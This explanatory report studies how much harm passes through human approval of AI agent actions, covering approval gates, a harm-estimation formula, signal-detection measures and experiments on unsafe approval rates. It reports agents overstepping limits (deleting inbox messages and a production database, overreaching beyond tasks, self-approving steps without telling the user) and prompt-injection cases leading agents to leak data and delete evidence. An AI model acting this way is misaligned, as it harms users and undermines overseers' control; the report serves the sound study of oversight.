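# How much harm still passes through human approval of AI actions

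## What is a correctly gated but mistaken approval?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses software tools to do things such as read mail, edit files, run commands or send payments on a person's behalf. Many agents can propose such an action but cannot carry it out until a person or another component authorises it. This design is called authority separation. The proposed action waits at an approval gate until a reviewer, the person with the power to decide, allows or refuses it.

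An approval is mistaken when the reviewer should have refused the action, given what the user wanted and what the action would do. A gate of this kind does not prevent such mistakes, because it only stops an agent from acting without permission. The resulting harm is easy to overlook because the records show a system working as designed.

### Who proposes, who approves, who executes

In an invented but ordinary case, an employee of an online shop tells an agent to free up space in the company's database by clearing out old records. The agent looks through the tables and drafts a command that would delete every order placed before 2019. The agent cannot run the command itself. The software around it holds the command back and shows the employee a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action. The employee reads the prompt and presses "allow". The software, which has access to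 the database, then executes the command, which deletes the orders.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, divide authority more finely, into nine powers that include issuing a command, vetoing it and changing the policy for later decisions. In their taxonomy, approval is consent to one concrete request. It does not establish that the policy behind the request is sound, or that the action will take place. They also warn that two components drawn separately on a diagram are not separate if one can rewrite the other's rules, switch it off, route around it or create everything it accepts as input. The last condition is important when the second component is a person. An employee who knows only what the agent has written about the deletion can still veto it, but must decide on evidence that the agent supplied.

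One reason to separate the powers is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. Agents often carry login credentials that stay valid for a whole session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AgentCap* that an attacker therefore doesn't need to break an access check, only to redirect an agent that already has the authority. Their system puts a policy engine between the agent and its tools. The engine checks every proposed call and, if the call passes, issues a short-lived token for that action alone. For example, it would refuse a payment if the recipient came only from a document the agent had read, and not from any source the policy's author trusts.

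Separating the agent from whatever judges its requests is useful even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI has a second model judge its Codex coding agent's requests to leave a restricted workspace. It explains that an agent optimised to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Some decisions need knowledge that only the user has. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of a request to delete all temporary files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the project works and what its owner does with the files, so no list of forbidden commands can settle it.

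The separation guarantees that an action has been permitted. In AgentCap, a proposed effect reaches a tool only if it satisfies the configured policy, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state plainly that the mechanism cannot make up for a policy that permits too much. If an employee takes the policy engine's place, the guarantee becomes that no rows are deleted without the employee's consent. The design leaves the employee to judge whether they should consent. Engineers can inspect a written policy before they rely on it, but they cannot inspect the employee's judgement in the same way.

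### Four failures that look alike from outside

Now suppose the shop needed the deleted orders after all. The loss could have come about in four ways.

The command may have bypassed the gate, perhaps through a maintenance account that reaches the database without an approval prompt. Sometimes there is no gate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Nothing enforced the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox.

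The command that ran may also differ from the one the employee approved. Software usually builds an action in several stages, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how an approval can cover an earlier version than the final one. For example, "2019" in the command could change to "2024" after the employee clicks to approve it. Engineers address this by binding each approval to the exact action, which is the subject of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026).

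An approval may also involve no human decision. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that Claude, with a permission set to "Needs approval", sometimes let a model approve the step without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft this way. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, now openly allows something similar. Its Copilot reviewer can submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires, although the option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). An agent working through a person's account can also submit an approval in that person's name. This group also includes the Replit coding agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025, which Wang and colleagues trace to a configuration that gave the agent write access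 to live systems during development work. On that account, the error was in a setting that someone had chosen beforehand, not in anyone's answer to a request to delete.

The remaining possibility is that a person made the wrong decision. The prompt reached the employee, the employee allowed the command, and the database ran exactly that command. Such an action is correctly gated because the right reviewer approved it and it ran as approved. Fixing the other three failures would not prevent this one. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) shows the same problem with a model as the reviewer. The model checked answers before publication and released almost all of those that the evidence did not support. The publishing step then tied each decision to the exact text, which preserved the mistakes.

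A wrong decision can be hard to distinguish from an altered action. An approval is mistaken if the prompt shows the true command beside a misleading description and the employee trusts the description. But if the prompt shows only the description and the command does something else, the employee never approved the command that ran.

### What makes an approved action wrong

An approval is most obviously mistaken when the action does damage. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), which compares ways of supervising Anthropic's programming agent, grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. A ruinous action may still be one the user explicitly asked for.

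An action can also be wrong because it goes beyond the task, which Yan calls overreach. If the employee had asked only for a list of old records, deleting them would be overreach even if nobody ever missed them. Overreach often looks helpful. Yan's examples include phoning the airport to confirm a flight and reading bank activity to help with a trip budget.

An approved action can also break a restriction that the user stated. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both on the permitted list, and the file name looks unremarkable. Sending the file breaks the restriction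 because of where its rows came from, several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A cumulative violation could also happen in the shop. Suppose the employee had said to keep everything connected with open warranty claims, and the agent had earlier moved those claims in among the old orders. The deletion command would not show that the claims were among the files to be deleted.

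Reviewers disagree about where to draw these lines. In one arm of Yan's experiment, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Thirty people approved the unrequested call to the airport, but only 12 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Both approvals were wrong judged by the task, though the airport call looks like good service judged by what people want from an assistant. Yan distinguishes these two standards as task authorisation and personal preference. They can also conflict when an action is within the task. Paying for a ride that the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want the agent to ask first.

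Any count of mistaken approvals therefore depends on the standard used to judge them. A count that gives the airport call and the timesheet equal weight is a poor measure of harm. Excluding every action that reviewers liked would be worse, because the count is meant to test whether they were right to approve.

### What reviewers approve in current products

The basic unit of approval is a single command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text commands to the operating system) or reach the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar setup for Codex, with a sandbox that limits what the agent can access and an approval policy that sets when it must stop and ask.

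A plan covers more of the agent's work than a single permission prompt. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the problem, writes out what it intends to change and normally edits nothing until the user approves. The user can then choose to review each edit or let the agent proceed with fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic suspects the gap reflects carelessness about commands, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine steps. Some of the plan rejections are also surely ordinary editing, since the option for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change.

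Code changes are usually proposed in a pull request, which someone reviews before the change becomes part of the program's main version. Here the person who requests a change can also be separated from the person who approves it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it.

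With a standing rule, the user decides once about actions that nobody has yet proposed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order, in which rules that forbid actions apply first, rules that allow them apply next, and a person reviews whatever is left. The allowing rules can be very broad. By Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allowed almost anything. If the shop's employee had such a rule and the agent ran its deletion from a Python script, the deletion could have gone ahead without a prompt. The employee would have approved a category of actions rather than this deletion, so the loss of the orders falls somewhere between a wrong decision and no decision.

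Approval of single actions was a common safeguard for AI agents in the spring of 2026. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of 21 production systems that April, alongside configurable boundaries in 16 and written policies in 14. It has since become less common. Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* lets a reviewer agent assess Codex's requests to cross its sandbox boundary. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include deleting data from a shop's live database.

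### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping is approving a proposal without examining it enough to refuse it. Wang and colleagues write of users who turn into "OK-button machines", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who, after many clicks, stop paying close attention to what they approve. A person who clicks without reading has still used the power to decide, so any harm that follows counts as the result of a wrong decision rather than a missing one. But not every rubber-stamped approval is mistaken. If the old orders really were useless, the employee who never read the prompt did no damage, and the log of that approval looks the same as that of a careful one.

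Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and it can affect a reviewer who reads every word. Suppose the employee studies the agent's explanation of why the orders are obsolete, finds it convincing and approves without opening the table. The employee has examined the request to some extent, but only with evidence from the agent.

Some mistaken approvals happen even when the reviewer is careful and sceptical. If the reviewer sees only a request to send report.csv to the auditor, nothing on the screen gives a reason to refuse.

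## How can the harm that passes an approval gate be estimated?

The harm that passes an approval gate depends on how often the agent proposes something wrong, how often the reviewer approves it, and how much damage the wrong actions do. A reviewer who approves half of all wrong proposals may therefore let through no damage in a year, or a great deal. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main objective of human oversight. On that view, a gate should be measured by the harm that still gets past it rather than by the reviewer's error rate alone.

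Risk analysts commonly describe a risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Kaplan and Garrick set out this scheme in 1981, and *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to changes in AI agents that are already running. Zhao, Xu and colleagues point out that insurers, certifiers and the people who approve deployments need a loss figure before the agent acts. For mistaken approvals, the scheme can be simplified to a single multiplication.

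### From proposals to losses

The estimate starts with the number of proposals in some period, multiplied by the prevalence (the share that are wrong) to give the number of wrong proposals. Some of these never reach a reviewer, because a standing rule lets them run or an automated check stops them first. Reviewers approve a share of the rest, and someone may undo some of the approved actions before they matter. The estimated harm is the number of wrong actions that remain, multiplied by the average harm each one causes.

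expected harm = number of proposals × prevalence × share of wrong proposals that reach a reviewer × unsafe approval rate × share not undone in time × average loss

Suppose a programmer answers 200 permission prompts a day, one prompt in 1,000 asks for something wrong, and every wrong request reaches the programmer. Over 250 working days, that makes 50 wrong requests. A high value for the unsafe approval rate is the 86% that Anthropic found among paid testers, and a low value is the 24% that Hossain and colleagues found with a redesigned approval screen. The programmer would mistakenly approve 43 of the 50 requests at the high rate and 12 at the low rate. If the programmer's team undoes three quarters of these actions in time and each of the others costs €400, the expected harm for the year is about €4,300 at the high rate and €1,200 at the low rate.

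Each factor applies only to what remains after the earlier ones, so the average loss must be calculated from wrong actions that people approved and nobody undid. The average over all wrong proposals can be very different. Suppose 49 of the year's 50 wrong requests would cost €10 each, one would cost €100,000, and nothing is undone. Two programmers who each approve 43 of the 50 have the same unsafe approval rate of 86%, but one who refuses the €100,000 request loses €430, while one who approves it loses €100,420.

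The product also leaves out wrong actions that run under a standing rule, so a company could lower its estimate by writing broader rules even as the total harm grew. The company needs to add a second product for the unreviewed actions, with 100% in place of the unsafe approval rate. If half of the programmer's wrong requests ran under a rule, a wrong action would get through about every 5 days instead of every 6 at the higher approval rate, and about every 8 days instead of every 21 at the lower one. The change is smaller at the higher rate because review was stopping fewer wrong actions to begin with.

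### Why a high approval rate proves little

If one permission prompt in 1,000 should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. So a high approval rate, such as the 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts or the 93% that Anthropic gave in its earlier account of auto mode, isn't enough to show rubber-stamping.

approval rate = prevalence × unsafe approval rate + (1 − prevalence) × legitimate approval rate

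At that prevalence, the first term cannot exceed 0.1%. If two programmers treated sound requests alike, but one caught every wrong command and the other caught none, their approval rates would differ by a tenth of a percentage point. A programmer who refuses 3% of 200 daily prompts refuses six a day, which is thirty times the number of wrong requests. Nearly all of those refusals would have other causes, such as the user changing plans or preferring another method.

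An approval rate is more informative when wrong proposals are common. If 5% of proposals were wrong and users refused only 3% of all proposals, they must have approved at least two fifths of the wrong ones, even if they never refused a sound one. Anthropic may well be right that many users click by reflex, but the experiment with planted commands is better evidence for this than the 97% approval rate, which would be much the same whether or not they did.

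Researchers plant wrong proposals so that they have enough of them to measure how people respond. Half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' study were wrong, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's. Such studies don't measure how often agents make wrong proposals, and the artificial mix also distorts overall accuracy. Hossain and colleagues' participants decided correctly 68% of the time with a conventional prompt and 81% with a redesigned screen, but they approved fewer of the sound requests with the redesigned screen, 86% against 92%. If only one request in 1,000 had been wrong, the same behaviour would have given an accuracy of about 92% with the conventional prompt and 86% with the redesigned screen, even though the redesigned screen stopped more wrong actions.

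### Separating good judgement from readiness to refuse

The unsafe approval rate can mislead too. A reviewer who refuses everything has a rate of zero but makes the agent useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report the legitimate approval rate. Signal detection theory uses the two rates to measure how well a reviewer distinguishes unsafe actions from legitimate ones and, separately, how inclined the reviewer is to refuse. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

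In the theory, the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each proposal looks and refuses it when that impression passes a threshold. Wrong proposals look worse on average, but some sound ones look alarming and some wrong ones look harmless. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and sound proposals, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold and reflects how readily the reviewer refuses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look to an overseer, and c as where the overseer draws the line.

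Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. H is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer refuses, and F is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards refusing, and a positive c that the reviewer leans towards approving. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

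Here are four invented reviewers, each of whom judges 100 wrong and 100 sound proposals:

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Slow to refuse | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Quick to refuse | 98 | 90 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | no finite value |

The even-handed reviewer and the one who is slow to refuse are about equally good at telling wrong proposals from sound ones, although the first approves 16% of the wrong proposals and the second 50%. (This pair follows an example about remembering faces in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.) The reviewer who is quick to refuse approves only 2% of the wrong proposals but is much worse at telling them from sound ones. The formula does not work for the reviewer who refuses everything, because z of 100% is infinite. Stanislaw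 and Todorov report that most researchers set d′ to zero for this reviewer and for one who approves everything.

The formulas give a d′ of about 1.3 for the conventional prompt and 1.8 for the redesigned screen when applied to Hossain and colleagues' totals. Participants with the new screen were also more willing to refuse, with a c of about 0.2 compared with 0.75. If they had refused sound requests at the same rate but judged no better than participants with the conventional prompt, the unsafe approval rate would have dropped from 55% to about 43%. The rest of the fall, to 24%, reflects better discrimination. These figures are rough because they pool the decisions of 20 people per screen. The formulas also assume that the impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, which simple yes-or-no decisions cannot test.

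The distinction affects which remedy will work. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in their threshold rather than in their ability to see faults. Overall accuracy may not reveal either problem. In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some of them saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time. They were not measurably more or less accurate than people without AI, but they needed less evidence to accept that the theme was there.

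How readily a reviewer should refuse an action depends on how common forbidden actions are and on the penalty assigned to each outcome. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) considers a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's actions to send to a person for review. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to letting a forbidden action run and a penalty of 1 to sending any action, forbidden or safe, for review. With these penalties, the guard should ask a person once the chance that an action is forbidden exceeds 1 in 50. If only one action in 1,000 is forbidden and the rest are safe, evidence about a particular action must raise the odds that it is forbidden about twentyfold to reach that threshold. Turan chose these penalties, and different ones would change the threshold.

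### When a second check helps

Many systems put two checks on the same action, for example a model and then a person. If each misses 10% of wrong proposals, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that 1% get through. The general rule is slightly different:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The simple multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the second check does as well on the proposals the first one missed as on the others. If both checks miss the same proposals, the second adds nothing, and 10% still get through. Independence is often assumed for convenience. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models ways of combining human and AI decisions, assumes it "for simplicity".

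Two separate checks can make related errors because some wrong proposals are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of the wrong proposals are easy to recognise and half are hard, and each check misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Then 1% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones pass both checks, an average of 13%. Each check misses 30% overall, and multiplying those overall rates would give an estimate of only 9%.

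In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the auto-mode model judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers approved 910 and the model allowed 116. Subtraction from Anthropic's published counts shows that 110 would have passed both checks, modestly more than the 100 or so expected if the errors were independent. The testers were less likely to refuse the commands that most needed a second check, refusing only 5% of those the model allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

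Errors are more strongly correlated when the monitor and the reviewer rely on the same evidence. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a monitor traces where each file came from and supplies the facts on the reviewer's screen. It found 89% of violations in a separate test, and those it misses never appear on the screen. The 24% rate comes from a study in which the displayed facts were correct. If reviewers approved every request whose violation the monitor had missed, the overall rate would be about 32%.

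Checks with different inputs avoid some of this. Anthropic's auto mode scans the material an agent reads for hidden instructions, and a separate model then judges the agent's actions. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material it read, so a malicious web page that gets past the scan can't influence the model directly. An action that looks like what the user asked for could still get past both checks.

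### Which terms anyone has measured

The number of proposals is the easiest term to estimate, since software can count prompts. Experimenters have measured unsafe approval rates, though under artificial conditions. Data on how many wrong proposals reach a reviewer is fragmentary. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wider range of uses and found that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A model judged this from limited context, and involvement "in some way" may be far less than approval of each action. Neither figure shows how many proposals were wrong.

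The prevalence of harmful agent actions is mostly unknown. Anthropic collected 52 real examples of its agent overstepping, from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The collection omits any overstepping that nobody noticed, and it doesn't include the total number of actions the examples came from, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Estimates also depend on who labels the actions. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label 125 deliberately difficult actions. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87, so the share that needed approval or blocking was 64% for the cautious reviewer and 30% for the pragmatic one.

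If the assumed prevalence of wrong actions is off by some factor, the estimate is off by the same factor. At an unsafe approval rate of 86%, the programmer with 200 prompts a day approves a wrong action every 58 days if one prompt in 10,000 is wrong, and nearly two every day if one in 100 is. Comparing two gates is more reliable, because the prevalence cancels out if both receive the same proposals. The gate with the 86% rate then lets through 3.6 times as many wrong actions as the one with the 24% rate. The harm differs by the same factor only if the actions they let through are equally damaging and equally easy to undo.

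Changing one term also changes others. A filter that removes 150 harmless prompts from the programmer's 200 leaves the same wrong requests among 50 prompts, so the prevalence of wrong requests at the gate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. The product of the terms changes only if the programmer judges the remaining prompts differently. In Turan's simulation, which assumes that reviewers get worse as requests pile up, more danger gets through when every action is sent to a person than when only a selection is.

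The nearest figure for how often actions can be undone is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share could be much higher among wrong actions, and a reversible mistake still does harm if nobody notices it in time. Logs often lack the necessary detail. Zhao and colleagues show that if a log records whether harm occurred but not at which step, an assessor cannot establish from it whether stopping the agent would have prevented the harm. In their tests, the missing timing raised the level of harm an assessor had to allow for by up to 2.5 times.

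The average loss may be the hardest term to fill in. Anthropic's severity scale ranks a leak of all a company's source code above the deletion of production data, but it doesn't quantify either loss. The scale therefore doesn't show whether ten deletions are worse than one leak, a comparison the formula requires.

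## How often do people approve wrong actions by AI agents?

Researchers have measured the unsafe approval rate more directly than any other term in the estimate. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people without special aid approved between a third and nearly nine tenths of the wrong actions they faced. An average of these figures would mean little, because the experimenters asked different people to catch very different things.

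### One dangerous command in a coding session

The highest unsafe approval rate, 86%, comes from an Anthropic study of coding in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. The swap changed just the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

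With so many testers, sampling error alone would put the approval rate between about 84% and 88%. A bigger uncertainty is whether testers approve actions as working programmers would. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and anyone who guessed that the environment was disposable had little reason to protect it. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. The published results don't show which influence was stronger.

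It is also unclear how hard the commands were to recognise, because Anthropic calls them "clearly dangerous" without listing them. That could mean a command that wipes a disk, which most programmers would spot, or an upload to an address that looks wrong only to someone who knows the company's systems. Nor is it clear how skilled the testers were. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article and as "paid developers" in its chart of the result, with no breakdown by experience.

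Anthropic had a commercial interest in a poor score for human reviewers, because such a score would support its decision to make auto mode the default. The figure appears in the announcement of that decision, beside a much higher score for auto mode on the same commands. In the announcement, Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours, and reports that business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which reduces the scope for biased scoring, but whoever chose the commands and the setting could still have influenced the result.

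No one can calculate d′ from this experiment either, because the formula requires the share of harmless prompts that the testers refused, and Anthropic published only their answers to the dangerous one. If they refused 1% of the harmless prompts, d′ would be about 1.2. If they refused 5%, it would be about 0.5, and if they refused 13.6%, it would be zero, because they would have refused harmless prompts as often as the dangerous one. The 3% refusal rate among Claude Code's real users is no substitute, since those users were different people with their own reasons for refusing. The testers also refused less often late in a session, so a single d′ would average over attentive and inattentive periods.

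The average player of a browser game did much better with similar commands, missing one threat in three. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes the game, in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats. The results cover 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 runs.

About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. When shown a routine command that clears out old build files, players blocked it 45% of the time. Players had chosen to play a game about dangerous commands, knew that threats were coming and lost points for approving them. A programmer trying to finish a feature has no such warning, so the game probably overstates how well people catch threats in ordinary review.

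### Everyday actions that go beyond the task

Yan studied people who don't work in software, and the wrong actions in the study were mostly unrequested rather than dangerous. The 113 participants, all US residents, received $10 and took about 11 minutes on average. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and wrapping up the trip. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach.

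Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the first group, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model had already sorted the actions, so eight ran automatically and 44 people allowed or denied the other ten. In the third, 35 people first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. They could let the assistant act automatically, have it ask first, or forbid the action. Five harmless kinds of action fell outside the categories and always ran.

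The table gives the share of permission prompts that people approved for each overreach action.

| Overreach action | Person reviews every action | Model sorts first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
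| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who reviewed every action approved 96 of 238 overreach prompts, or 40.3%. The airport call accounts for nearly a third of those approvals. Without it, the rate would be 32%.

This group also refused 5.9% of the required actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7. They could tell overreach from required work fairly well, but leaned towards approving. Their d′ varied widely between actions. Measured against the same required actions, it was about 0.4 for the airport call and 2.4 for the public post. The same people would have looked like much worse judges if the script had included more actions like the call.

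The second group should have had an easier job. The model sent them all seven overreach actions and only three required ones, and they knew the assistant would ask for approval of actions it was unsure of, so a prompt was a sign that the action might not fit the request. They still approved 142 of 308 overreach prompts (46.1%).

Their d′ works out at about 1.3, because their refusals of required actions were concentrated on the three actions that reached them. That doesn't make them worse judges than the first group, because all three actions involved spending money or deleting something, while the first group also judged easy cases such as adding the trip to a calendar.

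Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. Of this group's 245 overreach actions, 148 went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these, and only 15 ran automatically under a permissive rule. Every private-data action in the script was overreach, so forbidding the category would have blocked nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants forbade it.

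Many of these approvals also went against what the participants had said they wanted. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an example and later received a prompt for the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details, and others may have clicked without much thought, but Yan's data can't distinguish the two.

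The 66.8% approval rate exaggerates the difference between the groups because people who had forbidden a category never saw its prompts, leaving more permissive participants to answer them. Of all overreach actions, including those that a rule allowed or blocked, 60% went ahead, still well above the first group's 40%. After adjustment, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than reviewing every action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. The smaller gap between standing rules and model sorting was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

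Another weakness of the standing-rules group is that 19 of its 35 members weren't randomly assigned. Yan recruited them for this group alone, after randomly assigning the other participants to the three groups. Among the 94 participants who remained from the random assignment, the gap between standing rules and full review was 25 points, so the late recruits don't explain it. The rates of 40.3% and 46.1% don't depend on the late recruits.

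### Watching an agent at work

Sometimes the reviewer watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong, instead of answering a prompt for each action. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using 16 websites that each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors into choices against their interests. A shop might pre-tick a box that shares the customer's data, or make registration look compulsory when it isn't. The 22 participants did half the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other half. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal.

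Oversight seemed to help. Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues report that people did better when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in ten, ties in four and worse results in two. About 11 people contributed to each percentage, so one person's result could change it by about nine points.

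The 85% also partly reflects Operator's own behaviour. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, supervisors had nothing to refuse in most tasks. In the remaining five, they failed to avoid the manipulation about 46% of the time. The failure rate was 75% for the misleading registration page and 67% for a page that disguised important information, but 20% for the pre-ticked box.

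People working alone failed in about 67% of those five tasks, so supervision still had some value. But participants often avoided a trap they hadn't seen because they stopped the recording when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Every site contained a manipulation, so the study could not measure how much sound work the same habit would have stopped. When asked about the items Operator had passed over, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones."

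In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier step, whether people notice that an agent is working against them. Their 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, then answered whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. In another, a malicious email led a mail assistant to send out private information and then delete the evidence.

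Among people who saw a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. Li and colleagues report that only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The comparison between warnings is shaky because they describe three groups of about 100 people each in the study design but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

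The 8.6% doesn't imply an unsafe approval rate of 91%, because participants weren't prompted to approve the harmful step and some of the attacks left little trace on the screen. A prompt naming the recipient of the private information might have alerted people who saw nothing odd without it. The result is still a reason to worry about approval gates that show reviewers only what the agent reports.

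Programmers face a related difficulty when an agent hands over finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a defect in two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent before submitting it.

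They handed over code with the hidden defect still in it in 43 of 71 tasks, or 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 6 minutes on those where they didn't. Suspecting a problem but failing to identify or repair it also counted as a miss, so the 61% doesn't measure inattention alone.

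### Why the rates differ

The next table compares the experiments. It leaves out Li and colleagues, who measured noticing rather than approval, and includes only the conventional prompt from the four screens that Hossain and colleagues compared.

| Experiment | Who decided | Share of proposals that were wrong | Wrong proposals approved | Sound proposals refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 86% | Not published | Unknown |
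| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 36 programmers | 4 tasks in 6, half of them with hidden defects | 61% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 55% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Yan, model sorts first | 44 people outside software | 70% of prompts | 46% | 11% | 1.3 |
| Tang and colleagues, five patterns | 22 people | 5 tasks in 16 | About 46% | Not measured | Unknown |
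| Yan, every action reviewed | 34 people outside software | 39% | 40% | 6% | 1.8 |
| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | 34% | About 33% | Not published overall | Unknown |

The most obvious difference between the top and bottom rows is how often threats appeared. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, while the game's players saw a threat about one time in three. Someone who has seen only harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. But the players also had a warning and a scoring system, so the comparison can't show how much the frequency of threats contributed.

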